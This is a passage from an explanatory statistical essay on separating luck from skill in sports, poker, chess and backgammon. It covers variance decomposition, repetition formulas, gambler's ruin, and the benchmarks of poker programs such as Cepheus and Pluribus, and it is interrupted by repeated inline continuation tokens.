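The fast format also gives players less time to think, and Lambrecht can't separate the effects of the clock and the chips because they change together. The Omaha result is less certain than the others because only 153 people had played 25 regular matches, so the top 1% is one or two players. But the drop from regular to fast play is so large in both games that it's hard to attribute to a few unusual players.

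### Splitting the variance of season records

Sports leagues have few teams, but each plays a fixed schedule, which allows a simpler method. Suppose every team were equally good and each game were a coin flip. Some teams would still finish well ahead of others. A single game, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a team's share of wins over *n* games has a standard deviation of

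0.5 / √*n*

If every game were a coin flip, the standard deviation of the share of games each team wins would be 0.121 over the 17 games of an American football season, 0.055 over the 82 of a basketball or ice hockey season and 0.039 over the 162 of a baseball season. Records in real leagues vary more than this because the teams aren't equal. If luck and skill are independent, their variances add up, so subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance gives the variance due to skill. Gilbert and Wells trace the method to Michael Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation* (2012), in which luck's share is the luck variance divided by the observed variance.

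For *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner collected the results of more than 300,000 games played in five leagues over more than a century. In American football, the average season had 14 games and the standard deviation of win shares was 0.210, a variance of 0.044. Luck accounts for 0.25/14, or about 0.018, which leaves 0.026 for differences in skill, a standard deviation of 0.16. A team one standard deviation better than average would therefore win about 66% of its games in the long run.

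The table does this for all five leagues, with a small correction for ties, which reduce the luck variance. The last column gives the researchers' own measure, the share of games won by the team with the worse record at the time. They count a tie as half an upset.

| League | Average games per season | Observed standard deviation | From luck alone | Left for skill | Luck's share of the variance | Upset rate |
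|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English soccer | 40 | 0.102 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 46% | 45.2% |
| Baseball | 156 | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 23% | 44.1% |
| Ice hockey | 71 | 0.120 | 0.055 | 0.107 | 21% | 41.4% |
| Basketball | 79 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.139 | 14% | 36.5% |
| American football | 14 | 0.210 | 0.133 | 0.163 | 40% | 36.4% |

How much luck affects results in a sport depends on whether you measure a single game or a whole season. Baseball has frequent upsets, but its season is so long that most of the luck averages out. Football has few upsets, yet luck makes up 40% of the variance in its season records because teams play so few games.

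The Noll-Scully ratio, a popular index in sports economics, has this problem. It divides the observed standard deviation by the one that luck alone would produce. Baseball gets 2.1 and football 1.6, so football looks like the more evenly matched league, although its better teams win far more reliably. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, list other weaknesses of win-loss records, including that teams play unequal schedules and that the records ignore the score.

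Lopez and colleagues converted the betting odds on about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016 into win probabilities, and checked that teams won about as often as the odds implied. They used these probabilities to estimate every team's strength week by week. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of teams for each league and calculated the better team's chance of winning on neutral ground. The median chance was 67% in basketball, 64% in football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. The better team had more than a 75% chance in 27% of the basketball pairings and 20% of the football pairings, but in hardly any of the baseball or hockey pairings.

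Those figures mostly agree with the upset rates. But an upset rate based on records counts as upsets some wins by stronger teams that had started the season badly, so it probably overstates how often the better team loses. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that ignoring the first half of each season changed the rates by less than 0.7 points on average, which suggests that the error doesn't come mainly from early-season games.

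League organisers can offset the luck in single games with a longer season. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team finishes with the best record 31% of the time in baseball, 30% in football and 32% in hockey, although their seasons range from 16 games to 162. The figure for basketball is 45%, because its games are predictable and its season is fairly long.

Gilbert and Wells measure luck in single games, so their figure doesn't depend on the length of the season. They use a noisy-performance model and define luck as the share of total variance that comes from day-to-day fluctuation. Between 2015 and 2017 that share was 62–75% in football, 68–76% in basketball, 86–88% in hockey and about 90% in baseball. The football figures are the least certain because each season has only about 250 games.

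The same subtraction works on individual players. *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* (2026) applies it to the baseball hitters of 2025. Luck accounts for 66% of the variance between hitters in how often a ball in play becomes a hit, but only 21% of the variance in how often a struck ball becomes a home run. A batting average combines these two rates with how often the hitter makes contact. A companion analysis, *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (2026), concludes that contact behaves like a skill and that what happens after contact behaves largely like noise. Skill still has some effect after contact, because some batters hit the ball harder and at better angles than others.

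The variance of 0.25 per game is correct only when the teams are evenly matched. A team that wins 80% of its games has a variance of only 0.16 per game, so the simple formula overstates luck in leagues with very strong and very weak teams. The batting analysis avoids this problem by using each hitter's own rate.

### Skill chains and persistence

*Characteristics of Games*, the book from which Gilbert and Wells took their list of sources of luck, offers a measure that needs hardly any statistics. It is the length of the longest possible chain of players in which each one beats the next at least 60% of the time. Gilbert and Wells report a chain of 10 to 15 players for chess and 2 or 3 for the dice game Yahtzee.

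As a rough check, the Elo formula equates a 60% score with a rating gap of 70 points. Chess ratings run from about 1,000 for a novice to 2,800 for the world champion, which is enough for a chain of 26 players. The book's smaller number makes more sense if 60% means outright wins, since chess has many draws and a player needs a larger lead to win that often. If coin flips settled half of all chess games, each step would take 147 points and the chain would have 13 players, and if they settled three quarters, it would have five.

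The backgammon champion William Robertie counted the steps in skill between a game's best and worst players, where the better player wins 70–75% of the time at each step. Jerdee and Newman point out that this count grows with the number of players sampled, because a larger sample contains more extreme players. They instead count the steps between a typical pair of players, using a 73% chance of winning as one step. They found 0.7 steps for tournament Scrabble, 1.0 for professional basketball, 1.2 for online chess and 1.7 for international soccer.

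The basic test for skill is whether past results predict future ones, and the strength of that prediction can be measured. Duersch and colleagues compared each player's average score so far with the result of the next match. A regular player whose past average was 10 percentage points higher than another's had an expected score in the next match that was 5.3 points higher in chess and 2.8 points higher in poker. Past scores predicted future ones in every game they tested, including crazy eights. But even among regular chess players, past scores explained only 1.6% of the variation in single results, since chess players tend to choose opponents of about their own strength.

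A team's record can drop because its skill changed, so a drop doesn't by itself mean that the earlier record was lucky. Lopez and colleagues estimate that a team's distance from the league average shrinks by 31% from one season to the next in football and by 46% in hockey. Some of this shrinkage comes from the draft, which gives weak teams early picks of new players.

Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games*, combine persistence with learning. They split each player's matches into an earlier and a later half, and predict the later win rate from the earlier one and the number of games played. Chess scores highest, the card game rummy and the board game ludo fall in the middle, and the Indian card game Teen Patti scores lowest. Games that people keep getting better at score higher, so a game that players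 master quickly would score low even if it involved no luck. The score also depends on weights that the researchers admit are a matter of choice. The data on all the games except chess come from online gaming companies, which have a financial interest in which games the law treats as games of skill.

### When equal players make a game look lucky

Every figure above describes a game as played by a particular group of people. Duersch and colleagues point out that if all chess players were equally good, every match would be a toss-up and their method would class chess as pure chance. The same effect appears in real soccer results. In the English top division, the least predictable of the five leagues, nearly half the games are upsets. Among national teams, on Jerdee and Newman's figures, the stronger side of a typical pair would win about 85% of the time if no games were coin flips. The rules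 are the same, but national teams include both world champions and countries with hardly any professional players, while clubs in one division are much closer in strength.

Mauboussin calls the general effect the paradox of skill. As players improve and become more alike, luck decides more of their contests. By Gilbert and Wells's measure, luck makes up 20% of the variance when the standard deviation of skill between players is twice that of the day-to-day fluctuation. If players improve until the standard deviation of skill is only half that of the fluctuation, and the fluctuation stays the same, luck makes up 80%.

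Gilbert and Wells put luck's share at 64% among leading chess players, about the same as in professional football, even though chess has no dice or bouncing ball. The share is so high because the players are close in skill. For professional Go players they found 59%, and they conclude that chess at the highest level has more luck than Go, provided that the two samples cover similar slices of the best players. Closeness in skill may also explain why the $60 tournaments in Lambrecht's poker data have a slightly narrower spread than the $3.50 ones. He suggests that people who pay more to enter have more experience and are closer to the best possible play, and so to one another.

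A narrow spread in results can also hide large differences in ability that cancel out. Baseball hitters who frequently make contact tend to get less out of each contact. *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* estimates that the variance in batting average (on a logarithmic scale) is 39% lower than it would be if the two abilities were unrelated. An analyst who looked only at batting averages would see similar hitters and might attribute the remaining differences to luck.

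Matching players by strength can also distort ratings. If strong players meet only strong players and weak ones only weak ones, the best of the weak group wins as often as the best of the strong group and earns the same rating. Elo ratings can correct for this, but only if the groups sometimes meet. Online platforms that match people of similar strength make such meetings rare, so the spread of ratings comes out too small.

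These methods also cannot measure a player better than anyone in the data. Among regular poker players, someone in the top 1% beats an average one in about 65% of matches. If they all made the same mistakes, their ratings would stay close together, even if a player without those mistakes could win much more often. The spread in ratings measures only how much these players differ in skill. We would need a stronger player, perhaps a computer program, to find out how much better than the best of them someone could play.

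## Counting how many rounds skill needs

Ratings and season records show how large the better player or team's advantage is in one game, and in poker or baseball it is usually small. Over many rounds, a small advantage can make overall victory nearly certain. The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the advantage, the amount of luck in each round, and whether the rounds are independent.

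### From one round to many

Give the better player's result in each round a number, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The calculation needs three quantities:

- *n* is the number of rounds.
- μ (mu) is the edge, the better player's average gain per round.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the result of a single round.

Over *n* rounds the average gains add up, so the expected lead is *n*μ. If the rounds are independent, their variances add up too, to *n*σ², which makes the standard deviation of the lead σ√*n*. After a hundred times as many rounds, the expected lead is a hundred times larger but the scatter around it is only ten times larger. The total of many independent results also follows the bell curve approximately, whatever a single round looks like. Dividing the expected lead by its standard deviation gives μ√*n*/σ, so the probability of being ahead after *n* rounds is

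Φ(μ√*n* / σ)

Φ(x) (phi of x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

For a player who wins 55% of rounds, μ is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and σ is 0.995. After 99 rounds the expected lead and its standard deviation are both about 9.9, so the player is ahead with probability Φ(1), or 84%. After 999 rounds the expected lead is 99.9 and the standard deviation only 31.4, which gives 99.9%. (An odd number of rounds rules out ties.)

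Turning the formula round gives the number of rounds needed for a chosen level of confidence.

| Win rate per round | Rounds to be ahead 75% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1,140 | 6,760 | 13,500 |
| 53.3% | 105 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 55% | 45 | 268 | 536 |
| 60% | 11 | 65 | 130 |

Halving the better side's edge roughly quadruples the number of rounds it needs to win as reliably. This is why short playoff series help the better team so little. A team that wins 55% of its games wins a best-of-five series 59% of the time and a best-of-seven 61%. *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series* finds that, when home advantage is included, the two extra games improve the chances of the team that has it by at most 3.4 percentage points. Lopez and colleagues simulated playoffs of different lengths and found that baseball would need series of about 75 games for the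 stronger team to win as reliably as it does in basketball's seven-game series.

Repetition also overcomes a hard cap on the single-game win rate. In the poker benchmark, where the cap is 62.5%, a perfect player is ahead of a beginner 99% of the time after about 81 games.

### Checking a claim about poker

Heidelberg University says in its press release that a poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games after about a hundred games. Lambrecht puts such a player's win rate at 53.3% per game in ordinary Texas Hold'em. With μ = 0.066 and σ = 0.998, the formula gives a probability of about 75% that this player has won more games after a hundred.

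The press release gives the right number but words it incorrectly. If one player is 75% more likely than the other to be ahead, their chances are about 64% and 36%, which the formula gives after fewer than 30 games. After a hundred games, the better player is about three times as likely to be ahead. This agrees with the underlying research, in which Duersch and colleagues count the matches needed for the better player to have a probability above 75% of having won more than half.

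The figure of a hundred also depends on whose skill you compare. In the 2017 version of the research, the count was 59 matches among regular players, for whom one standard deviation was worth a 54.4% win rate. When the researchers included everybody, one standard deviation was worth only 50.9% and the count rose to 1,405. The formula gives almost exactly the same counts. Small errors in the edge therefore matter a lot, since a 3.5-point difference in win rate multiplied the number of matches by 24.

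### The critical number of repetitions

Some researchers have proposed using such counts to decide whether the law should treat a game as one of skill. In *Quantifying Skill in Games*, Fiedler and Rock (2009) define the critical repetition frequency as the point at which skill starts to influence the outcome more than chance does. They calculated it from data on 51,761 poker players, and Duersch and colleagues report the result as about 750 hands. Fiedler and Rock concluded that poker was a game of skill, but only for that sample.

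The usual threshold is a 75% chance that the more skilled player is ahead. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) derive this threshold in *Beyond Chance?* with the same arithmetic as Bewersdorff's 75% test, but they apply it to who is ahead after a series of hands instead of who wins a single game.

Potter van Loon and colleagues used a year of online poker data, with 456 million records, each showing one player's result in one hand. They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and took the best and worst 1%. They then drew a random sample of each group's hands from the second six months, compared the total winnings, and repeated this 25,000 times for each sample size. Using separate periods matters because luck in the first does not carry over to the second. Randal Heeb, an expert witness in the 2012 American court case on poker, had found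 that a few hundred hands were enough, but he measured playing style and winnings over the same hands. Good cards make a player look both aggressive and successful, so his count was probably too low.

The better group was behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. The repetition formula closely matches these results, predicting 48%, 43% and 4% for the other three when the ratio of edge to luck is set from the 1,000-hand figure alone. The better group's edge was 0.21 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), and the results imply a standard deviation of about 12 big blinds per hand, nearly 60 times the edge.

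The 75% point came after 1,471 hands, which would take a person playing one table online about 19 to 25 hours, though experienced players often play several tables at once. Ranking the players by raw win rate, without allowing for how reliable each rate was, raised the count to 2,139. Comparing the best and worst tenths of players, instead of hundredths, raised it to between 6,500 and 7,300. The researchers think direct matches between the two groups would need fewer hands, since in their data both groups mostly played against other people. But drawing hands at random ignores any runs of good or bad play, and such runs could make the true count higher.

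I don't see how a critical number alone can settle the legal question. With any edge above zero, the probability of being ahead eventually passes 75%, so every game that involves some skill counts as a game of skill if people play long enough. Somebody still has to decide how many rounds make up "the game". Potter van Loon and colleagues note that the choice could range from a single hand to a player's lifetime, and that no legislator seems to have specified it. Fiedler and Rock used their critical number to criticise the test of whether skill or chance predominates.

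### Playing until one side is broke

The repetition formula assumes that both players can keep going for all *n* rounds. In the gambler's ruin problem, they stake one unit per round until one of them has nothing left. Let the better player win each round with probability *p* and lose with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. If the player starts with *i* units out of a total of *N*, the chance of ending up with everything is

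(1 − (*q*/*p*)ⁱ) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)ᴺ)

In an even game, where *p* is one half, the chance of success with *i* units is *i*/*N*. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) proves the general formula by looking one round ahead. The chance of success with *i* units is *p* times the chance with *i* + 1, plus *q* times the chance with *i* − 1. Each extra unit therefore improves the player's chances by *q*/*p* times as much as the unit before it did. Adding up these gains, and setting the chance with all *N* units to 100%, gives the formula.

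For a player who wins 55% of rounds, *q*/*p* is 0.818. With 10 units each, the better player wins 88% of the time.

| Units held by each side at the start | Better player takes everything | Average length in rounds | Better player's chance in a match of that fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 69% |
| 10 | 88% | 76 | 81% |
| 20 | 98% | 193 | 92% |

With equal stakes, playing until one player has lost their whole stake favours skill more than a fixed match of the same average length, because one-sided games finish early and close ones continue until somebody has a clear lead. Doubling both stakes squares the better player's odds of winning, and tripling them cubes the odds. Lambrecht found that the best players beat the worst 54% of the time in fast poker. Cubing those odds would give 63%, a little below the 67% he found with three times the chips.

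Unequal stakes can reverse the advantage. If the better player, who wins 55% of rounds, starts with 1 unit against 19, the chance of winning the contest is about 18.5%. An evenly matched player in the same position would have a 5% chance, but the better player still goes broke in the first round 45% of the time. With 4 units, the better player has a 55% chance of never going broke, even against an opponent with unlimited money, and with 10 units the chance is 87%. A player with no edge is certain to go broke eventually against such an opponent.

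Sigman applies the same formula to an insurer that earns $1 a day and on some days pays a $2 claim. If claims come on 45% of days, the insurer makes 10 cents a day on average. With a starting reserve of $10, it still has a 13% chance of eventually failing, compared with 0.2% for a reserve of $30.

### When more rounds don't help

Everything so far depends on luck being drawn afresh each round. Suppose instead that any two rounds have a correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 if their luck is unrelated and 1 if it is always the same. The variance of the average result is then

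σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) includes a short proof. The variance of the sum of *n* results has *n* terms of σ², one for each round, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of rounds. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. The second part shrinks as the rounds increase, but the first does not.

The 55% player may have good and bad days. If the chance of winning each round varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two rounds on the same day have a correlation of only about 0.01. Yet after 999 rounds in one day the player is ahead just 83% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the rounds are independent. Playing more rounds that day can't raise the figure above 84%, because on about one day in six the player's chance of winning each round is below half. Spreading the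 same rounds over many days would remove most of the problem.

Pollsters often struggle to reach the same groups of people, so their errors tend to point the same way and can be hard to notice. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) warns that combining more polls often can't remove this shared error, and that its size can't be worked out from one election's polls alone. In 2016, polls understated one candidate's support in several American swing states. If each poll has a standard error of 4 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average of 20 polls has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 if they were independent. With a thousand polls, it would still be 2 points. A pollster who is wrong in Minnesota may also be wrong in similar states such as Wisconsin, and *Forecasting elections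 using compartmental models of infection* (2018) describes how a whole bloc of states can then produce an upset together.

The same limit applies when several AI systems answer the same question. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for groups of AI agents that debate an answer. If ten agents have an average correlation of 0.5, their average is slightly noisier than that of two independent agents.

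A 55% favourite in an election or lawsuit that happens only once has a 45% chance of losing. But a single contest may contain many rounds, as a poker match contains many hands. The number to use in the formula is the number of independent chances for skill to affect the result, which may be far larger or smaller than the number of contests.

Finally, extra rounds hurt the better player when one loss ends the series. Someone who wins 99% of rounds is almost certain to be ahead after a hundred rounds, but has only a 37% chance of winning them all. Defenders who must stop every attempt in a series of attempts to seize power have the same problem. In a knockout tournament where the weaker side wins a quarter of all games, the strongest of 16 teams has to win four games in a row and takes the title 32% of the time. With 64 teams it needs six wins, and its chance drops to 18%.

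A team can lose games and still win a league, but a league needs many more games than a knockout tournament. *Randomness in Competitions* estimates that the number of games needed to reliably identify the best team grows as the cube of the number of teams. With twice as many teams, neighbours in the ranking are half as far apart in skill, so each team must play four times as many games, and the league needs eight times as many in total. The paper suggests a short preliminary round to remove the weak teams, followed by a long league among the few that remain. Doubling the number of teams would then require about 3.5 times as many games instead of eight.

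## Finding the best possible play in poker and backgammon

The repetition formula turns an edge into a chance of winning, but most of the edges so far were measured between human players. In poker and backgammon, we can also measure people against computer programs, which now beat the best humans at both games. In one form of poker, a program plays so close to perfectly that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the difference.

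### What perfect poker looks like

A perfect chess player could make the same move every time a position came up, but a poker player who did that would give away their hidden cards. If you bet only when your cards are strong, your opponents will soon learn to fold whenever you bet.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot on the last round and you bet 100 more. Your opponent has a hand that beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand, and must pay 100 chips for a chance to win 200. Calling therefore breaks even if exactly one in three of your bets is a bluff. If you bluff more often, your opponent gains by always calling, and if you bluff less often, by always folding. Your bluff risks 100 chips to win 100, so it breaks even if your opponent calls half the time.

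When both players have found this balance, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in a two-player game where one wins what the other loses, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in the better seat. The player can still lose any particular hand, or a whole evening of hands.

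Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the best possible play. It is the average amount per hand that the strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and always made the best reply. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Someone who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, while professionals consider a win rate of 0.05 big blinds per hand sizable.

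### A form of poker that is essentially solved

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em has only two players and fixed bet sizes, yet it has about 319 trillion situations in which a player must make a decision. In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that plays it almost perfectly. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, report that the best possible opponent would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand against it.

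Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it worked out how much better or worse every other choice would have done, kept a running total for each choice, and picked the choices with higher totals more often. In a two-player game like this one, repeating the process brings the strategies closer to an equilibrium. The computation went through the whole game 1,579 times and took 200 computers 68.5 days.

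Bowling and colleagues based their standard for "essentially solved" on an imagined perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average result over all those hands would still have a standard deviation of about 0.0006 big blinds per hand. By the repetition formula, an opponent who knew every weakness in Cepheus would have about a 6% chance of being behind after that many hands.

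The team put Cepheus on a website and let anyone play it. Over 3,564,094 hands, it won 0.170 big blinds per hand. Many visitors were weak or soon gave up, so the team also looked at the 821 usernames that had played at least 500 hands. To keep luck out of the ranking, they ranked these players on half of their hands and measured Cepheus's winnings on the other half. Cepheus won 0.225 big blinds per hand from the bottom fifth and 0.087 from the top fifth. Its winnings from the top fifth were about the same as the dealer's advantage in perfect play, which is between 0.0877 and 0.0897.

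### Beating professionals at no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and nobody has solved it. As late as 2015, a leading program called Claudico lost to four professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand.

DeepStack, which came next, looks a few actions ahead at each decision instead of computing a strategy for the whole game in advance. A neural network estimates the value of the positions beyond that. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested the program against 33 professionals from 17 countries over 44,852 hands in late 2016. The program won 0.492 big blinds per hand.

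In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each of the four. They point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists, which probably explains much of the difference between the two programs' win rates.

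In 2019 their next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands of the six-player game, each against five professionals who had all won at least $1 million at poker. Its estimated edge was 0.048 big blinds per hand. Facebook, where one of the researchers worked, put this at about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar.

To turn these edges into chances of winning, we also need the standard deviation of a single hand. Bowling and colleagues give it for limit poker. The margins of error for DeepStack imply about 24 big blinds, and the significance level for Libratus implies about 14. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019) give a standard error of 0.025 big blinds in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, after an adjustment for luck that cuts the variance about ninefold. Without the adjustment, the standard deviation would be about 7.5 big blinds.

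| Program and opponents | Hands played | Edge per hand (big blinds) | Standard deviation per hand | Ahead after 100 hands | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, all website visitors | 3,564,094 | 0.170 | 5 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Cepheus, best fifth of regular visitors | part of the above | 0.087 | 5 | 57% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| DeepStack, 33 professionals | 44,852 | 0.486 | 24 | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |
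| Libratus, four specialists | 120,000 | 0.147 | 14 | 54% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Pluribus, five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 0.048 | 7.5 | 53% | 74% | 98% |

DeepStack's edge here is adjusted for luck. After 100 hands, each of these programs still has close to an even chance of being in profit, although professionals would call most of their win rates enormous. The 100-hand figures are also the roughest, because one all-in pot can decide so short a match. The experiment measured Pluribus's edge imprecisely. If the true edge is one standard error lower, Pluribus's chance of being in profit after 100,000 hands is 83% instead of 98%.

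### Taking luck out of the score

The professionals who played Claudico each spent dozens of hours at the table and played 80,000 hands in total, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for getting clear results from far fewer hands.

Suppose that, just before the last shared card, a program's position is worth an estimated 2 big blinds, averaged over all the cards that could come. The card dealt raises the estimate to 12. The scorer counts the extra 10 big blinds as luck and subtracts them from the program's result. After a bad card, the scorer adds the loss back. Averaged over every possible card, these corrections cancel out exactly, even if the estimates are poor. The adjusted score therefore has the same long-run average as the real one but varies much less, though poor estimates remove less of the luck.

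AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices. If a program is known to bluff a third of the time in some situation, AIVAT can adjust the score for whether it bluffed on this occasion. The program's strategy also specifies how it would have played every other hand it might have held. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of those hands, so AIVAT can average the score over all of them too. These corrections don't work for a human player's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

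Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the standard deviation fell by 68% when a simple program played itself, which also cuts the hands needed by a factor of about ten. For DeepStack, AIVAT reduced the 95% margin of error from 0.220 to 0.040 big blinds per hand, making the adjusted result from its 44,852 hands as precise as an unadjusted result from about 1.4 million.

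Eleven professionals finished the full 3,000 hands against DeepStack, and three were ahead in chips at the end. One had won 0.515 big blinds per hand, or about 1,500 in total. After adjusting for luck, all eleven were behind, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The repetition formula predicts that about two of the eleven would finish ahead by luck.

Pluribus also lost chips over its 10,000 hands against five humans at a time. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) call the match a striking use of AIVAT, since the adjusted score still showed that Pluribus was better than the humans. A program with an edge of 0.048 would be behind after that many hands about a quarter of the time, so the loss is consistent with Pluribus being the better player.

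Readers have to trust that the researchers fixed the estimated values before they saw the results. Kim and Sandholm tested what happens when researchers adjust the estimates afterward. By tuning them to the Pluribus hands, they could show with overwhelming statistical significance either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. In another test, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus result was correct. They also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain, which reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43% but could introduce some bias.

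### Pricing dice and mistakes in backgammon

Backgammon has dice but no hidden cards. Both players see the board and every roll, so a good program can put a value on any position without guessing what the opponent holds.

A backgammon position might be worth 0.10 points to you on average over the 36 ways the dice can fall. If you roll a double six and the best move makes your position worth 0.60, the roll gave you 0.50 points of luck. If you then choose a move that leaves you with 0.52, your error loses 0.08 points. A program can analyze a whole match this way, separating the luck of every roll from the points lost to every mistake. It can't do this as neatly in poker, where a bet that looks bad may be part of a good mixture of bets and bluffs.

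Programs surpassed human experts at backgammon decades ago, which Moravčík and colleagues credit to Gerald Tesauro's work, published in 1995. His program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself, as Cepheus did later. The full game remains unsolved. Bowling and colleagues note that hypergammon, a version with only three checkers a side, has an exact solution. For ordinary backgammon, "perfect play" therefore means the moves that the best programs rate highest.

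GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, part of the manual for a free program, sorts players by the average number of points they lose to errors per move. Players in the top band, "Supernatural", lose less than 0.002 points per move. The limit is 0.005 for World Class players and 0.008 for experts. Intermediate players lose between 0.012 and 0.018, and anyone who loses more than 0.035 is rated "Awful!".

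Error rates from different programs aren't directly comparable, because programs count decisions differently. GNU Backgammon's rates come out about 1.4 times as high as those of Snowie 4, an older program. The rates also favour the program that does the analysis. If GNU Backgammon uses its weaker setting to analyse a match between its weaker and stronger settings, it will rate the weaker one as the favourite. The luck-adjusted result avoids this bias for the same reason AIVAT does.

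### From rating gap to match-winning chance

Backgammon players usually play matches to a fixed number of points, and their rating formula allows for the length. For a player with a lead of *D* rating points in a match to *n* points, the probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n / 2000))

*Forget my last reply, didn't notice* (2008), a mailing-list post about GNU Backgammon, explains how to convert the difference between two players' error rates into a rating gap and put that gap into this formula. In the post's example, a gap of 47 points in a 15-point match gives the better player a 55% chance of winning.

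The formula is the Elo formula with a slope that depends on match length. In a 25-point match, it is identical to the chess formula. In a one-point match, each rating point counts for a fifth as much.

| Rating gap | 1-point match | 5 points | 15 points | 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 53% | 56% | 57% |
| 100 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 64% |
| 200 | 56% | 63% | 71% | 76% |
| 400 | 61% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

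The square root comes from the same reasoning as the repetition formula. It's an approximation, and players have argued about it for years. One complaint is that it undervalues skill in one-point matches, so a strong player can gain rating points by playing only those. The 61% in the table may therefore be too low. Backgammon Galaxy, a playing site, has revised its model since 2023, partly to fix a bug that gave the wrong win rate for players within 100 points of each other.

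### How much room is left above the best humans

A human backgammon player at the weaker edge of the World Class band gives up 0.005 points per move. If a game contains about 20 real decisions, that player loses about 0.1 points per game to a player who makes no errors. By one rule of thumb among players, this corresponds to a gap of 40–50 rating points. The perfect player would then win about 51% of one-point matches and 56–57% of 25-point matches.

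This estimate is rough because the number of decisions is an assumption and the rule of thumb may be inaccurate. Even if the gap is 100 points, the human still wins 36% of 25-point matches.

In limit poker, an Alberta program called Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007, and a newer version narrowly won one in 2008, so the programs and the professionals were about equally strong. These versions of Polaris lose 0.026 and 0.022 big blinds per hand to Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly. The best human players are probably about as far from perfect play, although humans and programs may make different kinds of mistakes. With an edge of 0.022 big blinds per hand, Cepheus would be ahead after 10,000 hands only 67% of the time.

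Games are easier to compare when the contests are of similar length. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) uses contests of four to five hours, about the length of a tournament chess game. Like Robertie's count, it measures the steps in skill from a complete beginner to the best human, where a player wins 75% of the time against someone one step below. Its rough estimates are 40 steps for Go, 14 for chess, and 8 for both backgammon and no-limit hold'em.

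The same steps can measure how far the machines are above the best humans. In the Libratus match, each human played about 1,500 hands a day, or about 750 in half a day.

| Contest | Stronger side | Human's expected score | Steps above the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, one game | Stockfish 14 against Carlsen | 2% | 3.6 |
| No-limit hold'em, 750 hands | Libratus against a specialist | 39% | 0.4 |
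| Limit hold'em, 750 hands | Cepheus against a player as good as Polaris | 45% | 0.2 |
| Backgammon, 25 points | Perfect player against a world-class human | 36–44% | 0.2–0.5 |

In chess, the gap between the best human and the best program is about a quarter of the gap between a beginner and a champion, and programs may still have room to improve. In the two poker games and backgammon, the machine is less than about half a step above the best humans. The best humans already have most of the skill there is to gain in these games, at least against careful opponents.

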